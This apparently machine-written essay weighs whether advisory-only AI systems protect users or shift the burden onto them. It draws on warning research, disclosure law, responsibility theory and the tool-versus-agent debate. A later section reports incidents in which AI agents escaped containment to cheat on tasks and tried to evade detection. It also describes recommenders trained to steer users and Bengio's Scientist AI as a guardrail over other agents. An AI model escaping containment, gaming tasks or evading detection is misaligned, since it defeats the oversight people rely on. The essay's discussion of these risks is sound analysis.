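# Do advisory-only AI systems protect users or shift the burden onto them?

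## What advisory-only AI is and what counts as protection

An advisory-only AI system informs, warns or recommends, but takes no other action. A chatbot that answers health questions is a familiar example. Suppose a man tells one that his chest has felt tight for an hour. The chatbot lists possible causes from indigestion to a heart attack, urges him to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to his arm, and adds that it is not a doctor. It is then up to him to act. If he misreads the answer, or understands it and goes to bed anyway, the system does not intervene.

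Advisory-only AI looks cautious, since software that cannot act cannot do damage directly. But it also leaves the user to catch whatever goes wrong, including the system's own mistakes. The dispute is over whether this arrangement reduces harm and respects people's choices, or mainly makes them answerable for errors they are badly placed to catch.

Real answers do not always contain every part of the imagined one. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 language models. According to the model they used as a judge, 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer that the answering model was not medically qualified. The 85% may be somewhat high, because human coders counted 74% on a sample where the judge counted 85%. Twenty-one of the 41 models included the disclaimer in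 fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. An earlier audit, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), found that disclaimers in language models' answers to medical questions fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The two audits used different questions and models, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

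### From informing to acting

Designs differ in how much they leave to the user. Phone calls and web browsing supply examples of nearly the whole range:

- Inform. Caller ID displays a name and number, and the person holding the phone draws the conclusions.
- Warn. Android phones can check whether a call that seems to come from a contact really comes from that contact's device. If it does not, a message appears that someone may be pretending to call from the number, as Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, explain.
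- Recommend. The same screen advises the user to hang up immediately.
- Ask for approval. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, prepares a purchase and waits for a yes or no.
- Act unless stopped. The Firefox browser's anti-phishing tool, as Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, described it, kept suspected fake sites from loading unless the user clicked a link to override it.
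- Act without asking. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app and ends the call if the bank is not calling, according to Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). The user gets a notification afterwards, as Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* sets out.

Advisory-only AI informs, warns and recommends. An approval prompt also leaves the decision with the user, but it falls just outside the term because the system then carries out that decision. The two designs differ in their default, which is what happens if the user does nothing. A scam call continues if the user doesn't read the warning, while an agent waiting for approval does not act, which is usually safer.

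Products do not always fit neatly into these categories. If someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number, Android shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before they can continue. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* presents this design as a way to break the scammer's spell. The user can still go ahead, so this is mostly a warning, but the forced wait is a small action. Descriptions can also blur the categories. Lynch and colleagues write that the bank-call feature "warns you", although according to Google's other account the phone hangs up by itself.

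*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a recent version for AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Advisory-only systems are closest to the operator level, where the agent may propose actions but executes none until the user approves. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable model can be limited to giving advice, so a developer who ships an advisory-only product has made a choice and can reasonably be asked to defend it.

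Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ranking automation on a single scale because it implies that more automation always means less human control. Surgical robots, for example, automate a great deal yet give the surgeon finer control than a bare hand would. Shneiderman also cites a refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. These stages define advisory-only AI more clearly than a level on a single scale does. An advisory-only system may automate the first three stages completely, but it never executes the action.

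### Disclaimers and warnings

People use the word "warning" for two different messages. One is a disclaimer about the system, such as "this answer may be wrong" or "this chatbot is not a doctor." The other is a warning in the stricter sense, which is about the world, such as "this payment looks like a scam." Someone who heeds a disclaimer relies less on the system, while someone who heeds a warning does what the system advises, so the two can work against each other on the same screen. For example, if a scam alert ends with "this alert may be mistaken," a hesitating customer has a reason to go through with the transfer.

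Cranor, a computer security researcher, distinguishes warnings, which alert people to take immediate action against a hazard, from notices, which describe something and leave the judgment to the reader. By that test, most AI disclaimers are notices. For example, "This chatbot can make mistakes" doesn't identify a specific danger or explain how to avoid one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism, which is recognising that an answer may need checking, from verification, which is checking it (with or without success), and reliance, which is letting it affect a decision. A general disclaimer aims to prompt skepticism and leaves the rest to the user. In the studies the paper reviewed, such disclaimers had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence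 was limited. Following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, so a message that makes people doubt everything equally will reduce the first but increase the second. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires some way to tell right advice from wrong.

### Protection compared with what?

A system protects someone if that person comes to less harm than under a stated alternative, so whether it protects them depends largely on the alternative chosen. Without any AI, the man with the tight chest might have gone to bed, and a chatbot that gets him to ring for help has then protected him a great deal. If he had typed the same words into a search engine instead, the first result might also have mentioned heart attacks. In that case the chatbot added little, or did harm if its tone was more soothing. A third alternative is a device that detects the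 trouble and calls the ambulance itself. Compared with that device, the chatbot may protect him less but lead to fewer ambulances being sent to people who don't need them.

Blanchard and colleagues found that studies differ in what they compare AI advice with: conventional search, the resources people ordinarily use, or the same AI without its warning. A finding that AI advice helped therefore means little unless the reader knows what the advice was compared with. The harm counted on each side of the comparison also has to include harm from unnecessary interventions, such as a phone cutting off a genuine call from the user's bank.

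Protection in this sense is separate from respect for choice. A system could reduce harm by constantly overriding people's choices, and someone might accept more risk to be left alone.

### Burden, responsibility and liability

Burden here means the attention, time, skill and risk of loss that a design leaves with the user. It is easy to slide from there to the thought that the user is also to blame, or must also pay. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, supply the distinctions that block the slide. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, they separate four senses of "responsible":

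- Causal responsibility: being one of the causes of what happened.
- Role responsibility: having a task or duty that goes with one's position.
- Legal liability: being open to punishment or a claim for compensation.
- Moral responsibility: being the author of what happened, in a way that can make blame fair.

On their account, causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability or moral responsibility. Moral responsibility also requires that the person could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Negligence, the main route to civil liability in common law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of the kind the duty covers.

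A practised fraudster coaches a bank customer over the phone, and she clicks through a scam warning and sends the money. The burden of reading and judging the warning was hers, and her click was a cause of the loss. Whether she is morally responsible depends on what she understood and how free she was while the fraudster was coaching her. Whether she, the bank or someone else must bear the loss is a separate question, and the law may decide it in her favour even if she was careless.

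In practice, burden and liability can fall on different parties, and either the provider or the user may end up liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. A doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may fare worse than the airline's customer did. Porter and colleagues warn that the doctor could become a "liability sink", bearing all the legal liability for a fault in the system. They also propose that a role is fair to assign only if the person can perform it, given their abilities and the support they have. Expecting a driver to take over an automated car instantaneously fails that test. The test also applies to users who are expected to spot a chatbot's errors on a subject they asked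 about because they didn't know it.

### From a message to a prevented harm

An advisory system prevents nothing until someone acts on its advice. In *Preface to the Special Issue*, Mayhorn and Wogalter describe the stages that lead to action, using a model from psychology called the communication-human information processing model. Attention must switch to the warning and stay there, followed by comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally behaviour. The process can stop at any stage, according to the research survey *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. Cranor adapted the model to computer security and added capability as a factor, having observed that designers sometimes ask people to do things they cannot do.

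The steps, in short, are to notice, understand, believe, be able to act, and act. The man with the tight chest must notice the sentence about the ambulance in a long answer. He must understand that "radiating" describes what he feels in his arm, and believe that the advice is meant for him and isn't boilerplate. He needs a working phone, and then he has to make the call at midnight, at the risk of feeling foolish.

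Losses along this path multiply. The following numbers are invented. Out of 100 dangers, a system detects 90 and issues a warning each time. Users notice 0.9 of the warnings, understand 0.8 of those they notice, believe 0.7 of those they understand, and are able to act and do act on 0.6 of those they believe:

90 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 27

About 27 harms are averted. No single step looks terrible, yet 73 dangers get through, and the system had correctly detected 63 of them. A perfect detector would avert only about three more. Raising the last step from 0.6 to 0.9 would avert nearly 14 more. (The multiplication is a simplification: Cranor cautions that people may skip or repeat steps.)

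Whether averting 27 dangers is a good result depends on the alternative. It is better than averting none, but if the same users would have spotted 30 of the dangers unaided, and stop looking once they have alerts to rely on, the system leaves them slightly worse off. A system that acted on every detection could avert up to 90.

That last figure leaves out false alarms, meaning warnings or interventions when there was no danger. Suppose the 100 dangers are scam calls among 100,000 calls, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. That makes 999 false alarms and 90 correct ones, or about eleven to one. People who have seen an indicator go off wrongly may take it less seriously, as Cranor notes, and here that would be reasonable. If belief falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the harms averted drop from 27 to about 14. A system that hangs up automatically does not depend on belief, but it cuts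 off 999 genuine calls.

Habituation is a different problem, in which people pay less attention to a message they have seen many times, and it can set in even if every warning is correct. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the abstract of a brain imaging study in which activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a security warning and fell further with later ones. People habituated substantially less to a warning that changed its appearance. So habituation mainly damages the "notice" step, while false alarms mainly damage the "believe" step. In Cranor's view, frequent warnings about small risks may also teach people to ignore similar-looking warnings about large ones.

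Disclaimers seem especially prone to this. A sentence that appears in 91% of a model's answers gives users almost no information about which answers to doubt. Approval prompts have a version of the same problem, which Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping", where disengaged users click yes without looking.

There are three positions in the disagreement about advisory-only systems. Defenders of advice, including Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues (2024) in *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making*, hold that AI should equip people to protect themselves according to their own goals, and should therefore leave the decision to them. Critics hold that advice mostly shifts the burden of catching errors, and often the loss, onto the party least able to bear it. Advocates of automatic protection hold that when a danger is serious and the system detects it reliably, the system should act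 by default and let the user overrule it.

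## The case for leaving the decision to the user

Defenders of advisory-only systems argue first that users are entitled to decide for themselves. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force an adult to do anything. His example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought that only the man can judge whether crossing is worth it, so others should warn him and then let him go. An advisory-only system likewise warns its user and leaves the decision to them.

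Medicine applies a similar idea through informed consent. A surgeon knows far more about surgery than the patient does but still needs the patient's permission. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), hold that people act autonomously when they act intentionally, understand what they are doing, and are free from controlling influences. People need information to reach that understanding. By the same reasoning, an AI system that knows more than its user has a duty to explain, but its knowledge gives it no right to take over. This argument doesn't require users to choose well, since a patient may refuse even life-saving treatment, but it does require more than a click of approval. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish genuine authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, and a patient who signs a form without reading it has given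 only the second kind.

Gyöngyössy and colleagues apply this outlook to AI, but their framework relies on "Boards" to help protect individuals. These are legally accountable bodies that oversee the tools a community uses, with auditors to check them. Although Gyöngyössy and colleagues are committed to defending human decisions, they concede that people can't be expected to filter the volume of machine-made fake news by hand, and they want to automate much of the checking.

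### What the user knows

Mill also thought that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. If one cancer drug risks numb fingers and another risks hearing loss, with equal chances of survival, a surgeon and a piano tuner might reasonably choose differently. A system with only the survival figures cannot choose for either of them.

The argument is weaker for facts than for aims. Users can type in facts, and medical records available to a system may contain details that the person has forgotten. Aims are harder to give a system, partly because people often work out what they want while comparing the options. Gyöngyössy and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that a self-driving car can decide when to speed up or slow down, given proper testing and social agreement about the risks, but are much more reluctant to let AI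 weigh social values or interpret legal norms.

Local knowledge can also be false. When a fraudster coaches a bank customer over the phone, she thinks she knows something the bank doesn't, namely that the payee is the bank's own security team. A defender of advisory-only systems could reply that most people who override a payment warning do know the payee. That may be true, but a system that lets them override the warning also lets her send money to the fraudster.

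### Refusing advice and undoing actions

Users can reject an advisory system's wrong recommendation before it does any harm, but a system that acts on its own may empty an account or delete files before they can intervene. How much this protects users depends on how often they reject the recommendations that are wrong.

Suppose a system is wrong with probability q. Acting on a wrong recommendation costs L, and acting on a right one gains B. The user rejects a fraction c of the wrong recommendations and a fraction r of the right ones. Compared with a system that acts by itself, advice saves q × c × L on average and forgoes (1 − q) × r × B. Ignoring the user's time, advice does better when

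q × c × L > (1 − q) × r × B

In an invented example, a system is wrong 5% of the time, and users reject half of its wrong recommendations and 40% of its right ones. If a right action gains £100, rejecting right recommendations loses an average of £38 per recommendation the system makes. If a wrong action costs £100, rejecting wrong recommendations saves an average of only £2.50, so automatic action is much better. Leaving the decision to users is better only if a wrong action costs more than about £1,520.

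The argument from reversibility is strong where a mistaken action does far more damage than a missed opportunity, as with deleting the only copy of a file. It is weak where the action is easy to undo, as when a phone wrongly hangs up on a genuine caller, who can usually ring back. Inaction can also be irreversible. A man with a tight chest who rejects good advice and goes to bed may die before he can change his mind.

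### Tool AI

Researchers who worry about very capable AI prefer advice for a reason other than the user's rights and abilities. They argue that a system with no goals of its own has fewer ways to do harm.

Holden Karnofsky made an influential version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), while he was helping run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky thought that a superhuman AI built this way would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 leading experts had checked the design, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops." He preferred what he called a tool, modeled on Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can use or "discard as I wish."

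He set out the difference as two short programs:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that score well.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action.

On this account, a tool could be as clever as an agent because both do the same calculation. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. If the tool needed more data, it could report that and explain how to collect it. He also distinguished a tool, which has no wants to restrain, from the kind of "oracle" the Institute discussed, which is an agent with wants of its own that people keep confined.

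Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied that the word "summarises" hides most of the difficulty. A chess computer's full explanation for recommending a move is a search through billions of positions. If a far more capable system recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction and have to trust it. Its designers could require explanations that users understand, but the program must then choose among explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, which is already a way of acting on the user. For example, a program scored on the accuracy of its forecasts might tell a patient that nothing can save him, and the forecast would come true if he gave up treatment as a result.

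Karnofsky replied that ordinary software handles this problem all the time. Google Maps doesn't reason as its users do, but it shows them what it proposes and why. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to support the comparison. Both have a point, because the comparison depends on what the user can check. A driver can notice that a route crosses a closed bridge, but a patient can't tell whether a DNA sequence will work by looking at it.

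YouTube shows that a system that only makes recommendations can still aim to change what people do. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts how YouTube switched from predicting the next video a user would watch to a method that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state." Viewers can still decline any video, but the training rewards the system for what they do later.

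### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities.

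It has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the data. Each theory gets a weight proportional to how well it predicts the data multiplied by a prior probability that favours simplicity. Every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

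P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories of how a drug works have equal weight, and the risk of serious harm is 1% under one and 31% under the other. A system that settles on one theory may report 1% with great confidence. The average is 16%, which would make most people hesitate. In practice there are far too many theories to average directly, so a neural network would have to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on small, specialised theories.

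The system would also treat its training text as evidence about the people who wrote it. If a web page claims that a herb cures cancer, the system should learn that someone made the claim and separately estimate whether it is true. A model trained to imitate text doesn't separate what people claim from what is true. To discourage self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask for the probability of an event assuming nobody ever sees the answer.

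One intended use of the Scientist AI is to check other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The main progress in 2026 has been theoretical. The work is now done at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a formal safety case. Its central requirement is "consequence invariance", which means that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. YouTube's recommender doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do chatbots trained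 on human approval, including those that only give advice.

The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The reasoning is that serious harm would take coordinated errors across many answers. Predictors that make such errors should be rare among those training could produce, and nothing in the training favours them. As a further safeguard, the system compares the log-odds of harm if it releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a set limit.

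The safety case depends heavily on its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step separating claims from facts must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. The experiments that would test the assumptions are still proposals, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The safety case also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. For someone asking a chatbot about chest pain today, an honest mistake is probably a bigger danger than a hidden goal, so even complete success would leave much of the ordinary problem of bad advice unsolved.

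This work is also difficult to use in defense of advisory-only products. The Scientist AI only makes predictions, but when it serves as a guardrail, the system around it can use its estimate to block an action by default, without anyone deciding to block it. The argument supports keeping goals out of the adviser, which is equally compatible with leaving the final decision to a person and with automatic protection.

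### Will systems that act displace systems that answer?

Branwen doubts that people will settle for tools even if tools are safer. The argument has an economic half and a technical half.

The economic half of the argument is that users would rather have results than advice. Human review also limits speed. If review takes half of a process's time, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the overall speed. In general, if review takes a share h of the time, the process can become at most 1/h times as fast. As the AI improves, the human may stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

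The technical half of the argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that receives a fixed dataset. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

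Others think AI tools themselves tend to become agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources. The most powerful of these may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

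Defenders have several replies. Karnofsky had already considered the worry that people would build agents to win a race for power. He thought anyone willing to ignore ordinary caution would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours agents and think only global coordination can change that, but they hope a safe way to get most of AI's benefits would make coordination easier. Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) Branwen lists as a dissenting view, argues that narrow tools will win out economically anyway. Prediction from fixed data may also keep supplying most of the intelligence, with only a thin layer of agency on top.

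Branwen's forecast that people will buy agents has been largely right. The leading AI companies now build them, and LawZero says its current research includes "agentic extensions" of its predictor. But the forecast doesn't show that agents are better for the people who buy them. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. Branwen also acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption. Where a law requires a human decision, as it could for surgery or large payments, advisory systems can remain in use even if they are slower.

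### When users carry out advice unread

A harder objection is that a system doesn't need the power to act if people reliably do what it recommends. Branwen calls drivers who follow a navigation app without thinking "appendages" of it. Together, these drivers can change traffic across a whole city, and sometimes they slow everyone down even though each driver's route is sensible on its own. Branwen expects users to check a tool less as they trust it more. Bengio and colleagues also grant that a system limited to answering questions still affects the world through the people it informs.

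A user who follows every recommendation rejects none, right or wrong, so c and r are both zero, and both sides of the inequality above equal zero. The advisory system then produces the same results as an automatic one, but later.

Defenders can reply that following advice without checking it can be reasonable. Someone whose navigation app has been right on a hundred trips has good reason to trust it on the next. Karnofsky allowed that people could drop particular steps of human review from a tool's data collection once experience had shown that the process worked. The user can also start checking again when more is at stake, which an automatic system may not permit. This reply is fair if people check more where the system is less reliable. If they trust it equally on a familiar commute and an unfamiliar drug, being able to refuse its advice does not protect them in practice.

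### What defenders have to show

The claim that advisory-only systems protect users holds only if users can judge the advice they get. Users can make some mistakes, but rejecting wrong recommendations must prevent at least as much harm as ignoring right ones causes. Experiments can measure whether it does, and defenders can't assume so just because the user has the last word.

Users must also keep a real ability to refuse. They need time to think and an acceptable alternative, and refusing must not be so burdensome that nobody does it. An employee who has to justify every departure from the software's recommendations, but never has to justify following them, will soon stop departing from them.

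Defenders could admit that advice protects people less than automatic action and still prefer it for risks that fall mainly on the user, because people have a right to decide for themselves. Mill, for example, would let a competent patient choose badly. This defence fails if users can't really refuse.

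## The case that advice moves the burden onto the user

Critics of advisory-only systems reply that making the final decision is worth little to someone who can't use the information that comes with it. Their argument began in American consumer law. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined laws that require one party to a transaction to give the other information to help them decide better. Lenders must state their interest rates, doctors must describe the alternatives to surgery, and police must read suspects their rights. The two law professors found several hundred such requirements, mostly by searching the statutes of three states.

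"The Failure of Mandated Disclosure", by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, concludes that requiring businesses and professionals to give people information for their decisions usually fails, and that better drafting won't fix it. Disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right information, businesses and professionals supply it clearly, and recipients read, understand and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think all three rarely happen together.

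### How disclosure goes wrong

Lawmakers tend to act after a "trouble story", such as a family that lost its home to a loan it didn't understand. With hindsight, someone can usually name a fact that would have saved the victim, so making businesses disclose that fact looks like a solution. Mandatory disclosure costs the government almost nothing. It appeals to supporters of free markets because it leaves prices and products alone, and to people who value autonomy because the consumer still chooses. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. If a disclosure then fails, lawmakers usually add to it, because they keep hearing new trouble stories but rarely hear one about a form that was too long.

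Disclosers have their own reasons to say too much. A doctor who must reveal whatever a reasonable patient would find significant can't be sure where to stop. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list more than twenty side effects of aspirin, from heartburn to a life-threatening allergic reaction. Leaving something out risks a penalty, while adding a line has little downside for the discloser. Even willing disclosers struggle to follow the rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote a scholar who says the Federal Reserve's pamphlets on complying with its lending rules did not comply with them.

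Readers then have to make sense of what they are told. In one study, researchers asked women of above-average literacy three simple questions about chance, such as how often a coin will come up heads in 1,000 tosses, and 30% got none right. Educated people struggle too. In the 1960s, FBI agents warned Yale staff and students of their rights, then politely questioned them about a draft protest. All of them waived their rights and regretted it after learning what the waiver meant. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think many people don't want to make such decisions, or at least not by gathering and weighing all the facts.

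### Too long and too many

Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two problems of quantity. Overload means that a single disclosure contains more than its reader can take in. For example, they cite a psychologist who estimates that suspects can probably process fewer than 75 words, while the rights warnings that American police read out average 96. Accumulation means that all the disclosures together take more time than anyone has, even if each is short and clear.

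Chris Consumer is a fictional character who illustrates how disclosures accumulate. He reads every one he comes across, including the sticker on his toaster's cord, the towing company's form, 3,350 words of terms on a news site and a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice. He falls asleep over his mortgage papers and doesn't get to the evening's football game until the third quarter. Accumulation differs from habituation, because a person whose attention never faded would still run out of time to read everything.

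Shortening a form helps only with the overload from that form, not with the number of forms people receive. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the book that grew out of the article, describes a mortgage form that a US regulator redesigned and that did well in laboratory tests. At a real closing, borrowers receive it with at least 49 other forms, easily more than 100 pages in all. If each form took four minutes to read, the stack would take at least 200 minutes, and halving the time for one form would save two. No single agency has the authority to cut the stack. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture where every lawmaker grazes without counting the loss to the others.

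A chatbot can overload readers by hedging an answer with nine caveats. A one-line disclaimer is easy to read, but the chatbot can repeat it under answer after answer.

### What the critics defend

*Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) introduced The Regulatory Review's series of essays about the book. In one of them, Ginger Zhe Jin makes the most useful objection, that disclosure can work even if consumers ignore it. After US water utilities had to publish contaminant levels, the large ones cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent, although customers can do little to switch their water supply. Dialysis centres that received bad public ratings later had fewer deaths, with no overall change in patient numbers. Richard Craswell, a law professor, calls such disclosures dynamic because they push sellers to improve, whereas static disclosures help consumers choose among products already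 on sale.

This is a gap in the original argument, but it does little to defend the typical AI disclaimer. If companies had to publish how often their chatbots gave dangerous medical advice, they might reduce the number even if no patient looked it up. "This chatbot can make mistakes" puts no such pressure on companies, because it is equally true of good and terrible chatbots.

Eric Orts, also in The Regulatory Review, lists successes that the book left out, including fuel economy figures for cars. He also objects that it treats the iTunes terms and conditions as mandated disclosure, when much of that text is legal self-protection by private lawyers. An AI company's voluntary disclaimer belongs with the iTunes terms, since it comes from the company rather than from overeager lawmakers, and the company may be trying to avoid blame.

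Lauren Willis accepts that disclosure often fails, but in her essay for The Regulatory Review she disagrees with Ben-Shahar and Schneider about the cause, which she thinks is governments' failure to regulate sellers. One case in their book involves a car dealer who hands over the keys before a lender has agreed to the loan. If no lender accepts the terms, the dealer can press the buyer into a more expensive loan or cancel the deal. A clearer form would hardly help a buyer who has already traded in her old car, but banning such sales would protect her. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that recommends dangerous drug doses. Its maker should fix the recommendations, and arguing over the disclaimer's wording distracts from that.

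Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied in The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites* that they had never said all disclosure always fails. They called the successes few and modest, and doubted that food labels do much for less literate shoppers, who need the most help. Their reply is fair about labels but much weaker about water, since customers who can't read a contaminant report still drink the cleaner water.

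Another objection, from Ryan Bubb's review of the book, *TMI?*, is that some disclosures are meant to influence people rather than instruct them, and the main critique doesn't apply to these. A scam alert that tells someone to hang up, for example, calls for one action and no study. Overload is therefore mostly a problem for disclaimers and long explanations, although short warnings can also fail if there are too many of them.

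### Who gains and who pays

Whether disclosure has failed depends on its purpose. In *Disclosure as Distribution*, Jeremy Sheff notes that some supporters believe people are owed information because they are autonomous adults. By that standard, a disclosure succeeds as soon as people receive it, whatever they do next. Ben-Shahar and Schneider instead judge disclosure by comparing its benefits with its costs. Sheff stresses that the benefits and costs are separate totals, and they can fall on different people.

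Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of Comcast, a cable company that let customers keep their right to sue if they opted out of compulsory arbitration within 30 days. Only customers who read and understood the small print would opt out, but the cost of their lawsuits went into everyone's bill. Suppose 10 customers in 100 opt out and gain £100 each, while all 100 pay £5 more. The total gain is £1,000 and the total cost is £500, so the clause passes a cost-benefit test even though the other 90 customers lose £5 each.

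AI advice can improve the average result while harming some users. A health chatbot, for example, might help users who know enough to spot its errors and harm those who don't. Critics who say that advice shifts the burden onto users are often objecting to this uneven effect, so a better average doesn't address their objection.

### Is AI advice a disclosure at all?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is harder to use against advisory-only AI because of what they suggest instead. They think that people facing a hard choice want advice more than data, such as a friend's recommendation, a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, or a doctor who proposes a treatment and asks the patient to confirm it. An AI system that reads the 50 mortgage forms and recommends a loan is much closer to this kind of advice than to the disclosures they criticize.

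But they require the adviser to be a genuine expert who truly serves the client, and they admit that this is hard to secure. A disclaimer is an admission that the system may not meet this condition, and it leaves the client to find out. So their argument is stronger against the disclaimer than against the advice itself.

### The nearest human

Researchers who study automation reached a similar complaint by asking who took the blame for accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. The term "moral crumple zone" refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

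Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Two workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let more cooling water drain away. The backup pipes carried no water because their valves had been closed since a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators. Relying on misleading readings, they decided that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

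Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the designers who provided no proper display and the managers who had ignored earlier trouble with clogging.

The comparison with advisory-only AI is imperfect. The operators had limited control over the plant, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a drug has complete control over whether to take it but lacks a good way to tell whether the answer is right. Elish's idea therefore applies only if being unable to check the advice is as disabling as being unable to control the machine.

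In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on how officials should supervise algorithms. Many of these algorithms are advisory by design. For example, a program estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant.

Green finds that people are bad at the supervision these policies expect. London police judged face-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people the algorithm would release. Explanations can make matters worse by increasing trust in wrong recommendations. The task is also strange. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

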